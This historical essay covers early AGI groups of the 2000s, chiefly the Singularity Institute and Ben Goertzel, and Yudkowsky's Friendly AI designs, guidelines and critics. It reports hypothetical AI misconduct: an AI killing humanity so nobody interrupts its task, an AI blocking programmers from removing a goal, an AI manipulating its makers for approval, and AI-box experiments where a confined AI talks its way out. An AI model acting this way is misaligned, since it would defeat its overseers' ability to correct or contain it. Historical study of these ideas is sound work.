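# Early AGI Organisations of the 2000s and Their Commitment to Safety: Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute and Their Contemporaries

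## What AGI and "Friendly AI" meant around 2000

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and reason in most of the domains where people can, rather than a program for one task. Between about 2000 and 2010, a few small groups openly aimed to build one, while most AI researchers avoided the goal. Some of them also believed that such a machine could cause a catastrophe if its makers built it wrong. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000, focused mainly on this danger. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran the AI company Webmind and then its successor Novamente, mainly wanted to build a general intelligence, and for a few years he was also the institute's director of research. Both men were working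 with ideas much older than their organisations.

### Why AI had turned to narrow tasks

AI research began with the goal of general intelligence, and several well-known projects pursued it directly. The General Problem Solver, an early program, split a goal such as solving a puzzle into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could finish each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and some letter-arithmetic puzzles but learned nothing from them. In the mid-1980s, trained staff on Doug Lenat's Cyc project began typing common-sense knowledge into a database in formal logic. Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to engineer a mind by putting all the pieces together. Cassio Pennachin and Goertzel reviewed these attempts in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought researchers had wrongly concluded from the Japanese failure that building a whole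 mind was a bad idea, when the mistake was trying to build one without a theory of mind.

According to Pei Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated), an online introduction to the field, mainstream AI gradually moved to problems in single domains, such as chess or medical diagnosis, in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. By the 1990s there was also a respectable argument for continuing this work, which was that the solutions to enough narrow problems would add up to a solution to the general one. Pennachin and Goertzel accepted this only in part. They argued that the best way to build one faculty by itself is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete system, so the finished parts may not fit together.

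Working on AGI was also embarrassing. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues treated it like working on a perpetual motion machine. Years later, Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, that many AI researchers had kept their AGI ambitions and even projects secret because they feared that talking openly would damage their reputations.

Goertzel's account of the stigma calls for some caution, because he was raising money and recruits for his own designs, and a story about a suppressed field suited him. Rodney Brooks (2018), a roboticist with no such stake, held that human-level intelligence was what drew most researchers into AI for its first sixty years, and that the lack of success shows only that the goal is very hard. Goertzel (2007) gave much the same reason himself when he asked why so few people worked on systems that reflect and adapt: "It's just hard." Researchers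 could also discuss the subject in mainstream periodicals. In *Eye on the Prize*, published in *AI Magazine*, Nils Nilsson (1995) predicted that efforts to build programs of general, humanlike competence were about to revive, with specialised programs as their tools. Both accounts are probably partly right, since plenty of researchers hoped for general intelligence in the long run but very few made it their daily work. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, complained in 2000 that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", a remark that Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) quoted at the start of their collection of papers, *Artificial General Intelligence*.

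### A new name for the old goal

The name comes from that collection. Around 2002 its editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, were looking for a title. They had been using "Real AI", but Goertzel knew it would annoy people by implying that their AI was not real, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI", but that term implied that every existing program was "weak". Philosophers, following John Searle, also used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Contributors wrote most of the chapters in 2002 and 2003, but Springer did not publish the book until November 2006.

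Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, had used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" before him, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud meant AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take a person's place in essentially any industrial or military operation. These systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

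The two definitions overlap, but they raise different worries. Gubrud described a substitute for human labour, and he worried about the states that would own it, because a war machine that runs itself never tires or refuses an order. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that controls itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". The program's own aims then become a worry too, and the AGI groups were occupied with this second worry.

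### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good set out the reason for thinking that the machine's aims might matter enormously. He described an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, including its own successor. That successor would be a better designer still, and the process would repeat, which Good called an intelligence explosion. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, quotes him as saying that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition that it was docile enough to explain to people how they could control it. Most of what was later called Friendly AI is an attempt to meet that condition, or to do without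 docility.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea in 1993 as the "technological singularity". As Gubrud summarised the argument a few years later, AI systems that reached human levels of general knowledge and reasoning could help engineer their own improvement. They would soon outperform the human engineers, technical progress would accelerate towards an essentially infinite pace, and nobody could foresee what would happen beyond that point. Some concluded that machines were bound to escape human control, or that people would have to change along with them.

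This version begins with a machine that is only as good as a person, whereas Good began with one better than everyone at everything. Gubrud thought the gap between the two was small because a computer that reasoned like a human engineer would work without rest, have immediate access to databases and fast calculation, and run on components that pass signals a million times faster than neurons. Its owners could also copy it, without the twenty years it takes to raise and educate a human engineer.

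Good's argument shows why a machine might improve itself repeatedly, but not how quickly. Suppose the first round of redesign takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds four years. More generally, if the first round takes a time *T* and each round takes *r* times as long as the last, all the rounds together fit within *T*/(1 − *r*), provided that *r* is less than one, though physical limits would end the series at some point. If *r* is one or more, the total time has no such limit. Each improvement then takes at least as long as the previous one, perhaps because the easy gains came first, and people have time to see what is happening. Good's argument does not give a value for *r*, and in 2000 nobody had measured it.

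The groups used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand its own design and rewrite it to become more capable. It would do this through recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version is better at making the next improvement. In a hard takeoff, an AI would go from roughly human to far superhuman ability too fast for people to intervene. A soft takeoff would take years or decades.

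By October 2000, Yudkowsky and Goertzel already disagreed about how quickly an AI would become more intelligent. In a message to a public mailing list that month, Yudkowsky (2000) reported that Goertzel seemed to picture an AI that grows more intelligent slowly and keeps operating within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise, or hard takeoff, was likelier or, failing that, that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. The case for overdesign does not depend on settling the argument about speed, because precautions made for a hard takeoff still work in a soft one, while people who count on years of warning are unprepared if it never comes. But overdesign takes extra work, and someone confident of a soft takeoff could reasonably think it not worth doing.

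"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are beneficial to people and stay so as it modifies itself. The capital F marks a technical term that has nothing to do with a friendly manner. The goals have to stay beneficial because a seed AI, which can rewrite its own design, can also rewrite or damage whatever made it safe. Giving an AI beneficial goals in the first place is also hard. In the same message Yudkowsky passed on an example of Minsky's, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, and it wipes out humanity so that nobody can interrupt the work. The AI has no malice, but people might get in the way of its task. Yudkowsky called this a case of a subgoal trampling a supergoal and considered it only an early stage of thinking about the problem, though it is still a useful introduction for newcomers.

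Goertzel never much liked the term "Friendly AI". He told Muehlhauser that it was unlikely to catch on with academics, industry or the press, and that he leaned towards "beneficial". He objected more seriously to Muehlhauser's definition of the research problem, which was to ensure that the first self-improving machines would be friendly to humans and remain so. Goertzel thought this definition assumed that self-improving machines were the thing to study. He preferred to ask how to raise the odds that the world stays acceptable by human values as AI passes the human level, which would also allow approaches that don't involve self-improving machines.

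### Lists, meetings and money

Most of the early discussion took place by email. The Extropians list belonged to a movement that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, and Yudkowsky posted there regularly before the Singularity Institute existed. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he started a list for "Singularitarians" in March 1999, and the first message on another list, SL4, went out on 6 February 2000. SL4 stood for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on a scale of how startling ideas about the future are, and its members treated superintelligent machines as a normal topic. Goertzel and Yudkowsky exchanged comments on Friendly AI there within the year. Another list, called AGI, was for people trying to build AGI systems.

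Meetings in person came later. In 2005 Goertzel began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main concern was human immortality, after convincing him that AGI systems could solve the biology of ageing. Klein tried to raise money for Goertzel's research but had little luck with investors, and decided that the subject needed a better profile first. This led to a workshop in Bethesda, outside Washington, on 20 and 21 May 2006, which about 40 researchers attended. Attendance was free, and Klein and Goertzel paid for the workshop themselves, with Klein paying the larger share.

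The first full AGI conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008. The conference became annual, and a journal started in 2009. Goertzel wanted the conferences to be neutral between approaches, so that a logician and someone modelling the brain could both feel welcome. This made it easier to gather a scattered field, and it also meant that nobody needed a view about danger to take part. The subject did come up in the workshop's proceedings, which Wang and Goertzel (2006) opened with an introduction answering eight common objections to AGI research. In Wang's order, the first objection was that AGI is impossible and the last was that it is dangerous.

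These efforts were tiny. Three people founded the Singularity Institute. More than five years later, in the winter of 2005–06, it held a two-month fundraiser in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, so it would raise about $200,000 if donors used the full match. Forty people was a good turnout for a free workshop.

### Judging safety commitment

These groups' commitment to safety covers what they accept about the risk of their own projects and what they do, spend or give up because of that risk. Five questions help in judging this commitment.

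1. Does the group accept that its own project could be catastrophic? Plenty of people will grant that somebody else's AI might be.
2. How fast does it expect events to go? A group that expects a soft takeoff can plan to watch its system and correct it. One that expects a hard takeoff has to get the goals right before the system starts redesigning itself, so a plan that is reasonable on the first forecast may be reckless on the second.
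3. What in the design addresses the danger? Other people can examine a proposed goal structure or a limit on self-modification. They can do very little with the builder's good intentions.
4. What would make it stop? If no result or warning sign would halt the work, then admitting the risk has changed nothing.
5. Who outside can check? A handful of people with unpublished code are otherwise marking their own homework.

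What the people involved said is much easier to document than what they did. They wrote constantly, and the archives still hold their timestamped emails, but a decision to drop a risky design or not to hire someone careless may have left no trace. Nobody was close to building AGI, either. Pennachin and Goertzel admitted that most of the projects in their volume were at an early stage of engineering and that some existed only as designs. A promise to stop before the dangerous point was easy to make when that point was so far away. How a group used its scarce money and working hours is usually better evidence of its commitment to safety.

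## The Singularity Institute from 2000 to 2004

Yudkowsky had plans for a superhuman AI about two years before the Singularity Institute was founded to build one. In September 1998 he announced a half-finished web document on the design of a seed AI in a mailing-list message, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998). One title he suggested for the document was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where "Power" meant a superintelligence. One section was headed "No Asimov Laws". The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots with fixed rules, starting with a ban on harming people, but Yudkowsky thought such rules would not last in a machine that could rewrite itself.

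A correspondent, Billy Brown, agreed with Yudkowsky about the rules but asked why anyone should build such a machine at all. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that December, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." He expected "grey goo", a runaway mass of microscopic machines copying themselves, to wipe out humanity within a few years of 2000. A superhuman AI might prevent this if it arrived first.

### A plan to build quickly

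The 1998 design gave the AI no final goal. The AI would suppose that some goal might be worth pursuing and reason from that assumption about what to do in the meantime. Yudkowsky called this an Interim Goal System. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained why he thought this was safer than a built-in goal. He imagined a rival AI, designed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that starts with the fixed goal of maximising joy. Both AIs would have precautions, such as an instruction not to harm people.

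That same day, Yudkowsky had decided that the kind of goal system in both designs was a clumsy way of storing decisions, so a self-improving AI would probably replace it early on. He thought the rival AI might then discard its fixed goal, because the goal came with no reasons and could look like a leftover of bad engineering. In his own design, the goals were chains of reasons spread through everything the AI knew, so the AI could translate them into the new system or work them out again.

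Yudkowsky had just found a basic mistake in his own architecture, and he concluded that it would have done no harm: "my old system would have made it with all major precautions and imperatives intact". He could not test this because no such system existed. By the autumn of 2000 he had changed the design anyway. He now thought that programmers could give an AI default goals, in case there was no "meaning of life" for it to discover.

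*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out how to get from a design to a working machine. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky posted version 1.0 to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000. He wanted the work finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for finishing ahead of nanotechnology, not the dates he thought most likely.

Programmers would begin with Flare, a new programming language, and Aicore, an open-source AI architecture that would prove useful by helping people write and debug software. If companies adopted it, an industry would grow around it and do much of the development. A research team would then turn the best version into a full seed AI called Elisson and, if their own computers were too weak, quietly rent a supercomputer for a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky expected Elisson to go quickly from well below human ability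 to well above it. He thought that, given a small laboratory, it could then develop nanotechnology within weeks at most and end death. If it got stuck at the human level, the team would have to announce it and hope for the best.

Yudkowsky did ask for precautions. A late version of Aicore was to have a safe and fairly complete goal system, since it might start improving itself in earnest. But he regarded political opposition as an obstacle to get around, if necessary by evading regulations or moving the open-source project to Australia or China. His haste was a safety measure only if grey goo was a few years away and a hurried seed AI was less dangerous. No nanotechnology capable of producing grey goo had appeared by the end of 2010.

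### The founding and the mission

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. Timelines gives the date as 27 July 2000, while a note that Yudkowsky added to the plan gives only the month.

According to the same note, much of the plan was obsolete because Yudkowsky had become more optimistic. In May he had released a second version of his design document, announcing it in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He now thought a seed AI might take far fewer resources than he had supposed. A private team would design it in three stages, without open-source volunteers and perhaps without an AI industry, and the original plan became the fallback. This mattered because the institute had almost no money. The original plan had put the cost of running one or two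 projects at between $100,000 and $1 million, and the cost of definitely reaching the Singularity at $100 million or more.

From 2000 to 2006, according to Timelines, the main charitable purpose the institute stated on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 the institute announced its tax-exempt status through the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, stated more explicitly that the long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI of more than human intelligence. The institute was also starting to urge other projects to adopt Friendly AI, but at this stage it mainly intended to build such an AI itself.

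### The design in *Creating Friendly AI*

In September 2000 Yudkowsky took a break from the main design document to write what he called a small subpaper on Friendly AI, which by his count took eight months. On 18 April 2001 he released a draft that was more than twice as long as the rest of the document (Yudkowsky, 2001, *“Friendly AI” appears at last!*). The finished version came out on 15 June, a day after the institute's Guidelines on Friendly AI, its recommendations to AI developers.

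In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since a self-improving AI would outgrow both. He also assumed that nobody could restrain it by force, so safety had to come from the AI's goals.

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI values only one thing for its own sake, Friendliness, which he called the supergoal. Everything else is a subgoal, and the AI values a subgoal only as far as it predicts that the subgoal will lead to Friendliness. For example, the AI has a reason to improve itself, because a more capable AI could do more good if it was still Friendly, but that reason disappears if an improvement would make it dangerous. Yudkowsky told programmers who wanted the AI to concentrate on improving itself to ask themselves why, and to give the AI that reason rather than make self-improvement a second supergoal.

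This was his answer to cases like that of an AI which, asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity. Solving problems for people usually leads to Friendliness, so the AI will usually try to do it. Solving one by killing everybody does not, so that method has no value to the AI, and Friendliness doesn't have to override a separate desire to solve the problem. The AI does have to predict the consequences correctly, though, and one that predicted badly could do great harm even if its only goal was to be Friendly.

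#### Why the AI would keep its goal

Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly seed AI would be able to corrupt its own goals but would not want to. It would judge a change to its goals as it judges any other action, by whether the change leads to Friendliness. Because it would know that its goals produce its actions, it could predict that a version of itself with an unFriendly goal would do unFriendly things. It would judge that result to be bad by its current goal, so it would leave the goal alone.

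He thought safeguards would survive only if the AI could see the point of them. "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI," he wrote. If a programmer swaps the AI's fast sorting method for a slow one, the AI will sooner or later notice and swap it back, because it has a use for fast sorting. Even if the programmer erases all trace of the method, the AI can invent it again. A safeguard that the AI understands would be just as hard to lose. But a mature AI would see no reason to keep an arbitrary rule, or to reinvent it once it was gone.

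Yudkowsky's approach still included safeguards. He expected a young Friendly AI to accept the same precautions it would presumably recommend for any other new and untested AI, since he thought an AI would lack the human tendency to make exceptions for itself. In the AI-box experiments, which began in 2002, he played a confined AI talking to a human gatekeeper, to show that confinement was an unreliable safeguard because the AI might talk its way out.

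The argument for keeping the goal works equally well for a bad goal. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI with three supergoals whose programmers want to remove one of them. If the AI lets them, its future self will pursue only two of its three present goals, so it will stop them, even if the goal they want to remove was a mistake.

#### Statements as evidence

He proposed making the AI uncertain about its own supergoal. The AI would treat the programmers' description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, and what they typed as evidence about what Friendliness really is. Because its goal would be Friendliness itself rather than the description, it would have a reason to let the programmers correct errors by revising its goals. He called this "external reference semantics".

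He worked through the arithmetic with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose the AI is 90 per cent sure that some action is Friendly. It believes that if the action is unFriendly, there is a 90 per cent chance that the programmers will tell it so. It also believes that if the action is Friendly, there is only one chance in 10,000 that they will wrongly call it unFriendly. A programmer now types that the action is unFriendly. The new probability that it is unFriendly is

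(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

A single typed sentence has raised the AI's confidence from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Yudkowsky said he had pulled the numbers in a matching example out of a hat, and the result depends heavily on how often the AI thinks its programmers wrongly condemn Friendly actions. If it thought they did so one time in ten, the same sentence would raise its confidence only to 50 per cent. The AI must therefore begin with great faith in its programmers' judgement, and it gets that faith from their own typed statements that they are reliable. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular. He replied that the AI could test claims about reliability against experience, but he accepted that no amount of reassurance might persuade an AI that began by thinking the programmers' statements worthless.

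Attaching probabilities to goals was not enough, either. If the AI treats the programmers' approval as the goal itself, it can get more approval by tampering with the programmers. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a comic series of conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The first AI starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer and refuses correction because it would mean fewer copies. The second decides that its true purpose is his satisfaction and offers to rewire his brain. The third understands that his words are only a guide to what a sane person in his place would want, and it accepts the correction, but only after it has converted the Midwest into copies. The last AI reaches the same wrong conclusion about the copies, but it asks him first because it reasons that a ten-second delay matters little compared with obliterating the Midwest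 by mistake.

#### What Friendliness was supposed to be

If the programmers' words are only evidence, they must be evidence of something, and Yudkowsky looked for it in what human beings share. He divided a person into the mental equipment common to practically everybody, the abilities that vary by degree, and the personal layer of beliefs and memories. The AI was to ground its morality in the first two and leave out its programmers' personal layer. He pictured laying all of humanity's preferences on top of one another. Selfish preferences would largely cancel out, since each person favours somebody different, while altruistic ones would add up.

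He was less confident about how an AI could judge and repair its own moral principles, calling his conclusion "still very tentative". He also conceded that, unless there is an objective morality that any reasoner would arrive at, Friendliness is in one sense unstable. An AI that lost part of its moral outlook could rebuild it from the remainder, but one that lost all of it would have nothing to rebuild it from. A philosopher might add that the traits humans share include a good deal of cruelty towards outsiders, which may not cancel out as neatly as selfishness does.

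Unlike the fixed rules it was meant to replace, the design gives the AI a motive for staying Friendly. It is less clear whether the AI could act on that motive through thousands of rewrites, and Goertzel soon objected that its goals might drift. Yudkowsky made his case in prose, diagrams and small examples, without a working system to support it. He was willing to go ahead without certainty, as long as the extra risk of using the Friendly AI available at the time, instead of waiting for a better one, was small compared with the risk of a catastrophe from other causes, such as nanotechnology or somebody else's unFriendly AI.

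### Flare and the search for programmers

Flare, a programming language, was the part of the old plan that the institute started. Yudkowsky had argued for funding it first, even though prototype AI work could begin without it. A programming language was easier to build than a mind and much easier to explain, and it would bring the institute contacts and credibility. He admitted he felt guilty about spending time on anything except AI. The institute formally launched the project on 23 July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin and officially cancelled it in 2003, according to Timelines.

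The institute recruited slowly. It appointed a volunteer coordinator in September 2002 and started a volunteer mailing list a month later. By April 2003, nearly three years after its founding, it still had not recruited the team that was supposed to build the seed AI. On 30 April Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. The institute announced Tyler Emerson as director in March 2004 and moved to California the following year.

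### The change of mind in 2002

By then, if his later account is right, Yudkowsky had already decided not to start building. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him and everyone else. He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also refused to take comfort in never having had any code to run, because he had fully intended to write and run it.

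The mistake he described was mainly one of attitude. He had acknowledged the danger for years and argued carefully that the wisest course was to press on at full speed. But the possibility of failure had never seemed real to him, even after he took up the problem of Friendly AI. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people and still doesn't wear a seat belt. Even if his arguments for accepting the risk were good, it could still have killed him. Being more careful than the competition didn't help either. In his words, "I was not being graded on a curve", so even the best of the candidate projects could end in disaster.

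This undercut the reasoning behind both the 1999 plan and *Creating Friendly AI*, where he had measured the danger of his own project against the danger of other people's technologies. He now thought that someone in his position should refuse to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. He did not know that, so he had to say he was not ready to write code. He recalled that this badly hurt his standing with other AGI researchers, who respected people who had code, or at least promised to write it once they had the money, and had no place for somebody who meant to build an AGI but was still working out how. He did not think the others were any readier. He thought they were heading into dangers he could now see, and they answered his warnings by saying that he could not be sure they would fail.

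A commenter under the post, apparently Shane Legg, objected that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the cautious group was unlikely to be first. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. That is fair, but it doesn't address the risk of a less careful group arriving first, which had worried Yudkowsky in 1998.

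This is Yudkowsky's recollection, written six years later for a blog on which he was teaching people to reason better, and a sudden and complete change of mind suited the lesson. Messages from the time are less dramatic. In a post of 9 December 2002, which a commenter later quoted back to him, he said he would like to see organisations working on enhancing human intelligence, and offered them his own ideas if somebody would provide at least a hundred million dollars a year. He said there was not enough attention for that and computers kept getting faster, which was why the institute was "for Artificial Intelligence". The commenter could not tell whether he wrote this before or after the realisation. It reads like his older view, that AI is the route to take because time is short, though it does show him weighing a slower alternative.

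The April 2003 appeal for programmers came after Yudkowsky's change of mind. It fits his recollection if he wanted people for work he would begin later, and a book on rationality is an odd priority for someone about to start coding. Flare's cancellation that year fits too, although Timelines records no reason for it. The institute's tax forms continued to list creating a self-improving AI as its purpose for another three years. On this evidence, Yudkowsky probably did stop planning to write code around the time he remembered, though the institute had done very little building by then, and he kept the goal of building an AI.

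### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky's next proposal for what a Friendly AI should want appeared around May 2004 under the name "Collective Volition", according to Timelines, and later became known as Coherent Extrapolated Volition. "Volition" here means what a person would want under better conditions. For example, if someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, their volition is to drink water. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wanted to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

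Like *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, the new proposal was meant to give the AI a morality that did not depend on its programmers. The earlier work had grounded morality in the mental equipment people already share, whereas the new proposal relied on people coming to agree as they learned and matured. This would allow humanity to outgrow its present values, including those of anyone who worked on the AI, but people might not agree on very much. Yudkowsky specified what the AI was to work out but not how, and nobody could easily check an answer that depended on what billions of people would think if they were wiser.

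He published it with several warnings. He wrote that defining Friendliness was a life-or-death problem, but not the one on which humanity's survival depended. An AI builder also had to solve the technical problem of keeping any well-specified goal constant while a system rewrote itself. He warned readers about things that are fun to argue about, since people could debate the ideal future endlessly without getting any closer to a safe machine. He no longer thought "Artificial Intelligence" was the right name for the technology and preferred "Really Powerful Optimization Process". He dated the text to May 2004 and joked that it should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, though he later added that the insight had taken two days.

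## The 2001 Guidelines on Friendly AI and Bill Hibbard's critique

The Singularity Institute knew that other groups might build an AGI first, so in June 2001 it published the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI as advice for them, alongside *Creating Friendly AI*. In the book's preface, Yudkowsky wrote that some of the recommended features might soon become necessary for "forward compatibility", meaning that a project should build its early, harmless system so that it could later take the safety features that a dangerous one would need.

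Politech, Declan McCullagh's mailing list on politics and technology, carried news of the guidelines in the spring of 2001, before the official launch. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky told McCullagh that he was not necessarily forecasting success, but that he had chosen the actions with "the greatest available probability of success".

### What the institute recommended

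The list below is a reconstruction from the book and the letters of a critic, Bill Hibbard. Hibbard cited four of the design recommendations by number in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) and named another a week later.

- **Recommendation 1** was a "Friendliness-topped goal system", with Friendliness as the supergoal.
- **Recommendation 3** dealt with changes to the content of the supergoal, which the AI was to treat as open to correction.
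- **Recommendation 4** used the words "valid" and "good". It probably matched what the book calls shaper/anchor semantics, in which the AI learns the principles behind its programmers' moral judgements as well as the judgements themselves.
- **Recommendation 5** was "causal validity semantics". The AI has to model how it came to exist and decide which influences on it were legitimate. If a typing error had put a wrong sentence into its goals, for example, it could trace the sentence back to the error and discard it.
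- **Recommendation 7** concerned the AI being "mistaken". Presumably the AI was to allow for errors in its own thinking.

The remaining recommendations can only be guessed at. Likely candidates from the book are the rule that subgoals have no value of their own, and a "controlled ascent", in which the AI delays a hard takeoff if its programmers ask it to.

The timing of the recommendations depended on what the AI could already do. Yudkowsky applied the idea of Friendly AI to systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, so recommendation 1 presumably took effect once an AI could make such plans. The Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, an online summary of the book, covers the later stages. The AI needed shaper/anchor semantics once its decisions began to depend on what its idea of Friendliness referred to. By the time it had any real general intelligence, the programmers had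 to understand those principles fully and to have tested the AI's ability to judge its own origins. Before a hard takeoff became even remotely possible, the AI had to be able to keep improving its own architecture and its understanding of Friendliness without a fixed limit.

The controlled ascent was a safeguard in this last stage. Yudkowsky wanted it to be quick, because a project that paused for too long could lose its lead to one that ignored Friendliness.

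### The case against regulation

Yudkowsky did not want Congress to turn any of this into law. In section 4.2.1 of the book's web edition, he argued that legislators would choose whatever sounded most plausible to them, and that they would choose wrongly. Every compulsory design feature he had heard proposed involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", in the spirit of Asimov's laws. People found such absolute rules comforting. Anyone who pictured an AI as a captive longing to dominate its makers would see most of his design as loopholes, since an AI that can revise its own goals sounds more dangerous than one with fixed orders. A committee would therefore tend to forbid the features he considered safest.

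Yudkowsky also thought nobody could enforce a good law, even one based on his own theory. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology included a rule that a self-replicating device should encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector could check that fairly easily and, with more effort, could check whether an AI has a particular kind of goal system. But he saw no way to check whether the programmers had been honest with themselves when they told the AI what was good. He compared a Friendliness law to one requiring modular code, meaning software in cleanly separated parts, because programmers who don't grasp the idea will produce code that only looks modular.

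This argument also counts against the Guidelines as a standard. If an inspector with legal powers cannot tell whether a project has complied, a donor is even less likely to be able to. Yudkowsky preferred informal pressure from people who understood the theory and could use their own judgement about how well a project was doing, but in 2001 there were very few such people.

Yudkowsky was harsher about giving up AI altogether, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000. He argued that computers would keep getting faster, bringing AI within reach of uncooperative countries, then smaller factions and eventually one person in a basement. He suspected that bans appealed to people who could not accept any risk of extinction. Such a person might reject a 20 per cent risk of extinction in favour of a plan with a 5 per cent chance of removing the danger completely and a 95 per cent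 chance of a 90 per cent risk. The plan's overall risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent. On a mailing list that spring, he accused Joy of treating a 60 per cent risk and a 20 per cent risk as identical disasters. The arithmetic for the plan is correct, but Yudkowsky made up the figures, and his conclusion depends on his claim that slowing down would raise the risk.

### Would the leading projects have the ablest people?

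Instead of regulation, Yudkowsky relied on the expectation that "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who would be most likely to handle Friendliness well. He considered a review board of distinguished scientists, which could do some good even if it understood less than the average researcher, as long as at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the projects more competent than itself, and he preferred to trust the process that put the smartest people in the lead.

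Elsewhere in the book he described conditions under which that process would fail. One was cheap computing. A chip in 2001 could do about a billion operations a second, and the figure was doubling every couple of years. Faster computers would reduce the skill needed to build an AI, until any good hacker might manage it, but they would not make it easier to make the AI Friendly. The process could also fail if funding mattered more than talent. The leading project might then be the richest one, and safety would depend on how many AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness.

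The number of competitors also mattered. Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of an AI, so a careful project would not fall far behind. But with vast computing power, a project could evolve an AI by trial and error, and Friendliness might then take up most of the programmers' effort. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that case but not a hundred, because one of the hundred would probably skip Friendliness and finish first.

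Another weakness of the premise is that people able to solve a problem may not agree that they have to solve it first. Yudkowsky's 1997 designs are an example, as he later recognised. By 2003 Goertzel and Peter Voss, who were both building AGI systems, also disagreed with his view that nobody should try to build a mind without a way to ensure its Friendliness. His supporter Durant Schoon acknowledged this disagreement on the AGI list. A committee might well have done worse than these people, but talent alone was a weak safeguard, and Yudkowsky's argument did not consider the people funding the research.

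### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made that omission his main complaint when he posted his critique to the AGI and SL4 lists on 9 May 2003. He expected the breakthroughs to come from individuals, many of whom would want AI to serve everyone. But corporations and governments would hire these people, or buy or seize their results, as he said governments had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations". The owners would give the AIs their own values, which meant profit for a company and political or military power for a government. He thought only a strong public movement could prevent this, by pressing for regulation and an agency to enforce it.

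Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was an accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, while anyone without that knowledge would lose control of the AI, whatever values they had in mind. He wrote that people who fought over the AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

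That explains why a selfish project might fail, but not why a competent one would be generous. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that someone capable of learning to build a Friendly AI would use the skill for anything "so small and mean". This extends the premise about bright researchers from their competence to their motives, which is doubtful because highly skilled people have often worked for narrow interests.

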